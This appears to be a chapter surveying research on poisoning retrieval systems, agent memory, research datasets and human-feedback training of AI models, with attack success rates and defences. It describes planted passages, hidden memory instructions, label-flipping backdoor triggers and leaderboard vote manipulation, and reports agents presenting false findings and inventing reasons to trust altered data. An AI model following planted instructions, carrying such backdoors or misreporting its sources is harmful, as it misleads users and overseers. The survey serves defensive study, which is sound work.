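The assistant reads the first five passages, two of which are planted. The article about Marlow's finances contains the same lie, but it ranks eighth, so it doesn't affect the answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must rank among the top $k$ passages for the question. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer once it has read the text. The overall success rate is therefore a product:

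$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If a system retrieves a planted page for 60% of questions, and the page changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 30% of questions.

The two conditions can conflict. A planted copy of the question will rank at the top because it matches exactly, but it contains no answer for the model to use. A convincing false passage may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from the question followed by a short false passage. On one set of questions, the system always retrieved planted copies of the question alone but gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false passages alone took 48% of the places in the top five and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. The two parts together produced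 it 97% of the time.

### Five texts among millions

The researchers tested this attack on three public question sets, whose document collections contain 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per set, they chose a false answer and had GPT-4 write five passages supporting it, each about 30 words long. The attacker could not see the collection or query the system, but knew the exact wording of the question. When PaLM 2, a large Google model of the time, wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer between 88% and 98% of the time.

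These settings favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so planted texts made up 96% of the passages retrieved for the first question set. To test the effect of genuine passages, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
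| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The kettle assistant read two planted passages, so by these figures the competitor would have about a two in three chance of success. A single planted passage was enough about half the time, even next to four genuine ones. The genuine passages may not always have contained the answer, though, since the system answered only 70% to 83% of questions correctly without an attack.

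*PoisonedRAG* counted an attack as successful if the attacker's false answer appeared anywhere in the model's response. When the researchers read GPT-4's responses to the first question set themselves, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. In one case, the planted text placed its claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification and then gave the true answer.

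The attack still succeeded on at least 94% of questions in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Its success rates on the three question sets were lower, at 72%, 58% and 52%, against an agent that searches in several steps and reasons about the results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one planted text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

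A bigger doubt is whether an attacker could get such texts into the collection. In the experiments, the researchers inserted them whole. They argue that an attacker could do the same by editing Wikipedia, and cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. But a question followed by a false answer would look odd to any editor who saw it in an encyclopedia article. The system would also split the article into passages without regard to where the planted text begins, so genuine sentences might dilute it. The assumption that an attacker can insert whole texts is more realistic when the attacker publishes their own website or works at the company whose wiki the assistant searches.

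### Thirteen words on a Reddit thread

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, assume a much more limited attacker. Their targets are deep-research agents, which take one question, run many web searches and write a report with sources. The attacker doesn't know the user's question or what the agent will search for, and can only do what any member of the public can, such as comment on a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. The researchers call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

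WARP works because agents retrieve the same pages for related questions. The researchers asked three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a cable subscription, finding brunch or choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and most of those came from Reddit. The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in the same group. Each agent had recurring pages in at least ten of the groups, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

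For each agent and group, the team picked the user-generated page that came up most often. Whenever the agent's own search returned that page, the team's software, which sat between the agent and the search engine, added about 13 words to the page's search snippet, the short extract shown with a result. The added words promoted an invented business or product. The team posted nothing online.

| Agent | Recurring pages | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, given that the search returned the page | Reports naming it, all runs |
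|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 54 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 163 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 40 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, counting only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%. In one example, the researchers added a sentence praising a fictitious Mexican restaurant to a thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

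Planting the words on three pages instead of one raised the rate across all runs to between 33% and 46%. The results also varied by subject. When the search returned the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the search never returned the altered page.

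The first test assumed that a search engine would quote the attacker's comment in its snippet, which a real attacker can't guarantee. In a second test, the team gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, using three threads per topic group. These words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but the agents still named the invented entity in 18% to 31% of all runs.

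Other conditions still favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their pages by watching what the agents retrieved for the same questions they later attacked, and the agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The simulation also couldn't test whether moderators would have deleted the comments, though later events provide some evidence. After an early draft came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying such attacks, and changed their rules. The team then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

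The researchers could only count commercial agents' citations, because attacking the agents would have meant publishing false content on the live web. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's references, so a planted comment could plausibly reach it. OpenAI Deep Research cited such pages only three times in 748 references, which suggests that a company can greatly reduce an agent's reliance on them, though nobody outside OpenAI can see what its agent reads without citing.

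### Claims, instructions and ranking signals

A planted text's content affects how well it ranks and how easily a defender can catch it. A false claim, such as the Marlow recall, gives the model wrong information to report. A hidden instruction directs the model to do something, such as leave Marlow out of the answer. A ranking signal, such as expert-sounding praise, statistics or phrases that match likely questions, is meant to make the system place one item above others. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting AI answer engines to cite a client's pages, relies heavily on ranking signals.

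Zou and colleagues compared planting false claims with planting instructions to give a particular false answer to a question. The false claims worked on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three question sets, and the instructions worked on 62%, 93% and 71%. False claims are also harder to filter, because a detector can look for instructions, but a false statement in plain prose looks like any other statement.

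Studies of product recommendation have reported success rates of around 80% for planted instructions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures are too high because the tests give the altered document directly to the model. In a real system, altering a document can also change whether the system retrieves it.

The team built a full system using Amazon product listings, in which a retriever picked ten products, a reranker cut them to five and a language model recommended three. For each shopping query, they altered the product that the reranker placed tenth before the attack, rebuilt the index and checked whether the product reached the final three. They ran 200 queries with keyword search and 200 with vector search. The table averages the two sets of results and compares them with a test that assumes the altered product is retrieved.

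| Planted text | Still retrieved | Recommended, retrieval assumed | Recommended, real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction, the same for every product | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE-Reason, persuasive text refined by a language model | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| CORE-Review, a variant of CORE-Reason | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| TAP, another method that refines text with a language model | 88% | 57% | 40% |
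| Token strings optimised against the model's parameters (three methods) | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Adding the same instruction to every listing made the listings less similar to shoppers' queries, so four in ten were dropped before reaching the reranker. CORE-Reason did slightly better with real retrieval than without it, because its text repeats the shopper's query and the retriever ranks such text higher. The optimised strings mostly failed at the reranker, which let through no more than 8% of those products even when the researchers guaranteed retrieval.

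However, a reranker doesn't always help the defender. In a separate test with retrieval guaranteed, reordering the ten products raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points because it moved altered products up the list. Cutting the list to five then lowered the rate by only 4.6 points.

The figures for PoisonedRAG and WARP may not be inflated in the same way. PoisonedRAG's texts had to outrank millions of others, and WARP's overall rate counts a run as a failure whenever the search missed the altered page. PoisonedRAG's main tests had no reranker, but its texts begin with the user's question, and text that repeats the query did best in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Their evidence is also narrow. A single model with 8 billion parameters did both the reranking and the recommending, and the system had no customer ratings or sales figures, which a real shop could use to demote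 a suspicious product.

### Notes that stay in memory

A planted page must rank high enough to be retrieved for each new question. An attacker who gets an assistant to save a note in its memory avoids this requirement, because the note keeps influencing answers even after the page that caused it is gone.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to exploit this, and called the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. The companies' websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the request the visitor expected, to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some of the links arrived by email. The prompt was part of the link's address, so a visitor could have read it by hovering over the button.

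Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced many of the buttons to free, ready-made tools, including one advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (search engine optimisation). A website owner could install one as a plugin without knowing how assistants store memories.

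The report shows that companies tried this, but it doesn't include how many people clicked, or how many memories or recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft illustrated the attack with a fictional website that ended up in an assistant's list of saved memories, so the mechanism is plausible. Microsoft also said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The sample came from links in email traffic, so it probably missed many buttons whose links were never emailed.

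The worst outcomes in the report are hypothetical. In one, a finance director forgets a click from weeks earlier and signs a contract with the vendor that the assistant now favours. If this happened, it would be hard to trace because the assistant's advice would look like the result of fresh research.

### Altered data for research agents

Some agents retrieve and analyse datasets, which gives an attacker another way to plant a false conclusion. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when someone downloads a public dataset, changes it and uploads the new version, falsely presented as an improvement.

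They did this for five topics. Data on police stops in Philadelphia, for example, ended in mid-2018, so the researchers added invented records up to 2024 that showed a trend in how often police stopped Black drivers. They made two versions of each dataset, one that contradicted what the original data showed and one that exaggerated it. Each version came with a README file, the usual description of a dataset, written to argue for the false finding.

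Three commercial agents then researched these topics: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The prompts mentioned no particular dataset, and one researcher wrote them without seeing how another had altered the data. The agents could search four public data platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle. The team stored the fakes privately to keep them off the open web, and changed the platforms' replies so that the fakes looked public.

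Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the altered dataset 84% of the time. In 49.6% of runs the final report presented the false finding with no caveat, and in another 9.8% it did so with some reservation or partial suspicion. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and in most of those they attributed it to an honest mistake. The two versions worked about equally well, which suggests an attacker could push a conclusion in either direction.

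Gemini reported the false finding without caveats in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis reduced the damage, but largely because the agents were less likely to download the altered dataset or keep it in the analysis. They were no better at recognising it as false. Some agents invented reasons to trust it. One claimed that the data came from a pre-registered study, meaning that the researchers had published their plan in advance. Others criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset, repeating complaints from the altered dataset's README.

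Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model to judge the reports, and its judgments agreed well with those of a human who checked a tenth of them. The main uncertainty is how often agents would find such a dataset in ordinary use. Even in the experiment, some agents missed it because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. An attacker would also need his version to rank well on the platform, and he could use fake accounts and downloads to raise its rank.

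The same attack could in principle also work against agents that look up procedures instead of data. A security agent that searches for advice on handling an intrusion might find a planted guide with instructions to delete the logs it needs. The guide would only have to look like ordinary professional advice, and the harm would occur when the agent followed it.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

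Operators can restrict a system to an allow-list of sources or block risky ones. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. With this block in place, WARP can't reach the system through those sites. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A model that graded the reports from 1 to 5 gave them 4.26 on average, down from 4.30.

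The researchers doubt that the grades capture what readers lost, such as first-hand accounts from people who have owned a product for years, so the loss may be greater than it looks. A blocklist also doesn't stop an attacker who sets up his own website. An allow-list would, but it would exclude every useful page that nobody has approved.

Cross-checking against more sources gives only limited protection. Zou and colleagues let the system retrieve 50 passages instead of five, so that at most a tenth of what the model read was planted. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one question set, and the longer input made every answer more expensive. Rewording the question before the search, so that it didn't exactly match the planted text, cut the success rates from 97%, 99% and 91% to 87%, 93% and 79%. Deep-research agents already consult many sources, but that protects them less when their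 searches keep returning the same few pages.

Filters that look for odd writing can completely fail to catch planted text. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high for garbled text, and found that snippets with planted text scored slightly lower than genuine ones. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore have removed real comments and kept the advertising. They also compared poisoned and clean reports on the same question, but the two were too similar for the comparison to detect poisoning.

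Having a language model check retrieved snippets would add an estimated 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it checked only snippets from user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if it checked all of them. The team did not measure how many planted texts such a check would catch.

Trained detectors do better on attacks they were trained on. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors, and none caught CORE-Reason or CORE-Review reliably. They then trained one of the three on examples from 104 shopping queries, and it detected nearly all seven attacks in their study. But when clean listings outnumbered altered ones nine to one, about 29% of its alarms were false. In a real shop, where altered listings are presumably much rarer than one in ten, most alarms could be false even if the detector misclassifies few listings. An attacker could also write text unlike the detector's training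 examples.

Checking provenance, meaning where material comes from and who vouches for it, gave the best result in any of these experiments. Gyevnár and colleagues had their agents run five checks on each dataset: whether credible papers cite it, whether people use it, whether its numbers look strange, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether someone might have manipulated it. The share of reports that presented the false finding without caveats fell to zero in 150 runs, though with that many runs the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Telling the agents only to behave like rigorous scientists left the rate at 16.7%.

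With the audit, agents used the altered data in 40% of runs, down from 86% without any defence, and they detected the problem in 77%. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with other datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. However, the researchers had made the altered data with little effort and hadn't tried to get it past the audit. A careful attacker could match the expected distributions, and one who uploaded several altered datasets could make them agree with each other. An attacker could fake download counts and upvotes even more easily.

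Separating data from instructions addresses only hidden instructions. The system marks retrieved text as material to read and is built to ignore any instructions in it. Microsoft lists this among Copilot's safeguards, along with filters for known attack patterns, but gives no figures for how well it works or what it costs. Even perfect separation would let the story of Marlow's recall through, because the story contains no instructions. It might also miss the "Summarize with AI" links, because their prompts reach the assistant as if the user had written them. Users whose assistant lists its saved memories can at least delete any they didn't ask it to save.

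## Manipulating the feedback a model learns from

An attacker who manipulates feedback only has to rate the answers a model writes, and doesn't need to get their own writing into a training set or a search index.

### How ratings become behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model predicts which of two answers a person will pick by giving each one a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

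$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, $r_A - r_B$. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the person picks $A$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which kettle to buy. Answer $A$ recommends a Marlow and answer $B$ recommends a competitor's kettle. A hundred raters compare the two answers, and 70 prefer $A$. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. The competitor then bribes some of the raters who would have chosen $A$ to choose $B$ instead.

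| Flipped labels | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted gap | Predicted chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | +0.85 | 70% |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | −0.41 | 40% |

With 30 flipped labels, the reward model scores the competitor's kettle higher, although most people still prefer the answer about Marlow. Twenty-one flips would have been enough to reverse the order. If the competitor could only add new votes, he would need 41, because a flip takes a vote from $A$ as well as giving one to $B$. A dishonest crowd worker can flip labels on the pairs he was hired to judge, while a user with a thumbs-up button can only add new votes.

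Large groups of people rarely judge the same pair of answers. In the dataset from the AI company Anthropic used in several experiments below, a single person wrote each prompt and chose between the answers, so nobody else could outvote a false label. Honest labels on similar prompts still reduce its effect, because the reward model fits all the labels with one set of parameters.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to score well with it:

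$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the model writes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many of them. The second term is a penalty, in which $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). No human rates the new answers, so the attack depends on the reward model corrupted earlier. The language model also has to produce the kind of answer that the reward model overrates, or training has nothing to reinforce.

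Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's score now measures how much more likely the model has become to write it. Training on a pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a flipped label directly changes the language model. The attack has to survive one training process instead of two. An attacker with a copy of the model and the data can also calculate which labels would do the most damage when flipped.

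### Poisoning the preference pairs

In the first experiments, described in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to create a backdoor that would switch off a model's safety training on any topic. They simulated a dishonest annotator in Anthropic's dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger word to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. They then ran the whole RLHF process on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

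The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would have shown nothing wrong.

Corrupting the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared after PPO only when the attacker had mislabelled 5% of the pairs (more than 2,000), although 3% was enough if the backdoor was limited to prompts about murder or if PPO ran through the data twice. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also made assumptions that favoured the attacker: nobody checks the labels, and the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, including those with triggers,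 in the PPO stage.

A year later, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried the same kind of backdoor on DPO with three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they picked the pairs to flip at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as with PPO. Leaving out the reward model did not by itself reduce the amount of poisoned data needed.

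The attack needed less poisoned data when the researchers chose the pairs carefully. They first trained a clean model with DPO, ranked all the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores, and flipped the preference labels on the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 after five passes through the data, the rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of the data poisoned this way and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection against PPO and gained little.

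The 0.5% figure assumes a great deal of access, because the attacker needs the whole preference dataset and a model close enough to the victim's to rank the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most damaging pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. The attacker also has to write triggers into the prompts. Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data even with careful selection, an amount the researchers call impractical.

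That last result suggests that Marlow's competitor would struggle to shift a model's general behaviour with flipped labels alone. But it concerns harmfulness across every topic, and teaching a model a preference about one brand of kettle might take far fewer flipped labels.

### Two weak attacks that work together

Both experiments examined the preference stage more or less by itself. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, and found that tests of single stages can be misleading.

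The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Replacing the refusals in 90 of these examples (2%) with harmful replies created a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor.

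The results changed when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. With DPO on the smallest model, poisoning the preferences alone reached 100% success only when the attacker flipped 2% of the pairs. When the attacker also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, flipping 1% or less of the pairs was enough for nearly complete success. With PPO, flipping 5% of the labels achieved almost nothing by itself, but it restored a backdoor the attacker had planted through the fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without erasing it.

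The PPO result also raises the possibility that the 5% poisoning rate that worked in the 2023 experiment understates what an attacker needs if he can alter only the ratings. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr had also used their poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning. They state that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it doesn't. The teams used different models and triggers, so each could be right about its own setup.

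Developers increasingly train models with rewards set by fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. This training uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip. But it can't replace human judgment on questions whose answers no rule can check, such as which kettle to recommend.

### Planting a fact with thumbs up and down

The annotators in these experiments write prompts and label answers for a living. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who, like any chatbot user, can only enter prompts and rate the answers with a thumbs up or down. This attacker can't write the model's answers, and so seems unable to upvote a falsehood that the model never produces.

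The attacker gets around this by asking the model to pick at random between a true sentence and a false one. He clicks thumbs-up when it gives the false sentence and thumbs-down when it gives the true one. The choice needs to be random because a model that already gave the false answer every time would learn little from further approval. Large commercial models do follow this instruction. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time of the test, gave the false sentence in 43% of samples.

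The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. One false fact concerned an invented animal called a wag. In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which the model chose the statement that wags exist rose from 5% before the attack to 51% after it, or to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to his prompts. Scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed.

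The attack worked even better with false financial news, raising the model's rate of choosing it from 34% to 80.7%. Just 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 honest ones still produced a rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for pre-training. They attribute this to hostile ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and don't counteract them. Rando and Tramèr had leaned towards share mattering more, because training twice on 3% poison worked less well than training once on 5%. But repeating the same examples may just be less effective than adding new ones.

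However, a multiple-choice test shows the model the false answer as one of the options. When asked what a wag is without any options, the model went back to its old answer in almost every setup. False answers appeared, in 16% of cases, only after the researchers raised the attack to 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, and no single user could supply half of the feedback to a popular chatbot.

Insecure code was the exception. After 200 hostile ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming answers. The model could already write the insecure version, and the ratings only had to make it the more likely choice. Hillel and colleagues suspect that introducing a new fact is harder because it has to override what the model learned in pre-training. Results also depended on the training method. With DPO, they report rates for the wag of only 11% in multiple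 choice and 5% in open-ended answers, although they describe the effect as comparable to KTO's.

These findings suggest that ratings are a poor way for Marlow's competitor to plant the recall story. They would work better for tilting a chatbot's recommendation, because it can already recommend either kettle. To do this, he would ask ordinary questions about kettles, upvote the answers that favour his own and downvote the rest.

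### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

The two best-known cases from deployed systems predate modern chatbots, and only one clearly involves learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within about 16 hours it had posted so many racist and abusive messages that Microsoft took it offline.

Some of the offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay required no learning, though people often say the bot learned hatred from its users. Tay would repeat text on request, so users typed "repeat after me" followed by a slur, and Tay posted the slur. Other offensive replies came without such a request. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Even this reply doesn't prove that users had taught Tay that day, because Microsoft had built it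 partly from public data, which could have supplied the phrase.

Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but he didn't say what it was. If it was the repeat function, users were misusing a feature, and each bad post had no effect on later ones. If Tay was updating on its conversations, users were poisoning it by supplying the training text as well as the reactions. Public evidence shows that many posts were echoes, but not whether Tay was also learning from its conversations.

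The Gmail case is less famous but fits the definition of feedback manipulation better. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's abuse research, described how groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to teach the filter to let them through. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say how much extra spam reached people's inboxes.

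A spam filter is easier for an attacker to understand than a chatbot. Every report concerns the filter's one decision, whether a message is spam, and the spammer can test the attack by sending himself a message. A person who rates a chatbot's answers may wait months for the next version, and then can't tell whether his ratings contributed to any change.

### What nobody outside the companies knows

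Developers rarely disclose how much weight they give to raw user ratings. A rating might go straight into training, or only help staff choose which conversations to examine. At least one company has trained a major model on these ratings, in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That case doesn't show how many ratings it takes to change an answer, because millions of honest users supplied them and the company chose their weight.

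No one has publicly shown that hostile ratings have altered a commercial language model. Hillel and colleagues worked with models of 7 billion parameters and note that commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Testing a commercial model would mean attacking a product that other people use. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly for a small bias towards one product, which perhaps nobody has looked for.

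### Votes that decide which model looks best

Manipulated ratings can also mislead people about which model to use, without changing any model. On LMArena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, then ranks the models by score. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so developers have a reason to cheat.

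Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three ways of manipulating leaderboard rankings on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. In strategic voting, the attacker votes for their own model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. Votes between other models help because the scores depend on one another. If a rival loses to a weak model, the rival's score drops, and the attacker's model may overtake it without being in the comparison.

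This simple rule raised models by up to 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the ranking before each vote raised them by up to 20. Both methods added up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total. Raising a model by two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 added votes.

The attacker has to identify which anonymous answers came from his model. For open models, Fleisig and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under each candidate model and chose the best match, which was right more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a company's interface, they compared the answer's text with a new answer from the candidate model, and were right 40% to 50% of the time.

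In strategic prompting, the attacker asks the kinds of questions that his model handles unusually well, then votes honestly, without needing to identify the models. When researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place. As few as 500 added prompts could shift some ranks.

In strategic nomination, the attacker enters copies of another model that loses to the attacker's own but usually beats its rivals. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, although most models gained between one and seven places. Combining nomination with prompting raised one model 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

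The researchers made all these changes on a copy of the data, so they didn't test the live site's defences. The number of votes an attacker needs grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the small rise that took 2,000 votes would take something like 100,000 in LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes. The site's smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, have about as many votes as the test data, so they are more realistic targets.

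### Limiting what a dishonest rater can do

The simplest defence is to require a login and limit how many ratings each account can submit. This makes an attack on a large leaderboard expensive. It does less against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where 100 ratings had a measurable effect, because one patient person could submit that many over a few weeks. An attacker can also open more accounts, but these cost money. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies manipulation of Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers rate each other's corrections to misleading posts. It attributes most of an attacker's expense to maintaining accounts and almost none to the votes themselves.

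Timing and location can reveal such accounts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend that operators watch for ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, and for a sudden jump in top ratings from one region or range of internet addresses. Their example is an invented travel assistant that a botnet trains to favour a fraudulent airline, and they don't measure how many real attacks such monitoring would catch. An attacker who knows about these checks could have his accounts wait for random periods between ratings. He would find it harder to hide that the accounts agree with each other. According to *Gaming Consensus*, a group of accounts becomes easier to detect each time it rates the same notes together.

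Operators can also track each rater's reputation and give less weight to unreliable raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this on real ratings from 172,780 active raters, replacing the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 of them with partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. The system gave these raters an average weight of between 0.46 and 0.63, below that of honest raters in every test. This is encouraging because more than half of the raters in the largest test were bad. But they were bad on everything they rated. Marlow's competitor could have his accounts earn a good reputation by rating fairly on other subjects before they rate kettles unfairly.

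Robust aggregation combines ratings so that a small group of false ones changes the result less. For leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, so that a large number of questions in Hungarian counts no more than any other group. They also tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest rise from strategic nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. For preference training, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO meant to tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. Any such method has to assume a limit, but a developer doesn't know how many labels an attacker has flipped.

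Searching preference data for poisoned pairs has worked poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three filters from research on image classifiers. The filters look for examples with unusual internal representations, unusual effects on training or high loss, and all three missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught 60% of the carefully chosen flips but few of the random ones, and would also have discarded many good pairs.

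Developers can also have one annotator write the prompt and another judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr point out. The trigger attacks on preference data need one person to put the trigger in the prompt and then choose the wrong answer. If these tasks were split, a lone attacker could still plant triggers or false labels, but would rarely get both on the same pair. The same idea would help against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* if developers used only ratings on prompts that somebody other than the rater had written. They would have to give up most of the feedback from ordinary conversations, where the person who asks the question also rates the answer.

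## Who attacks, and what state propaganda has achieved

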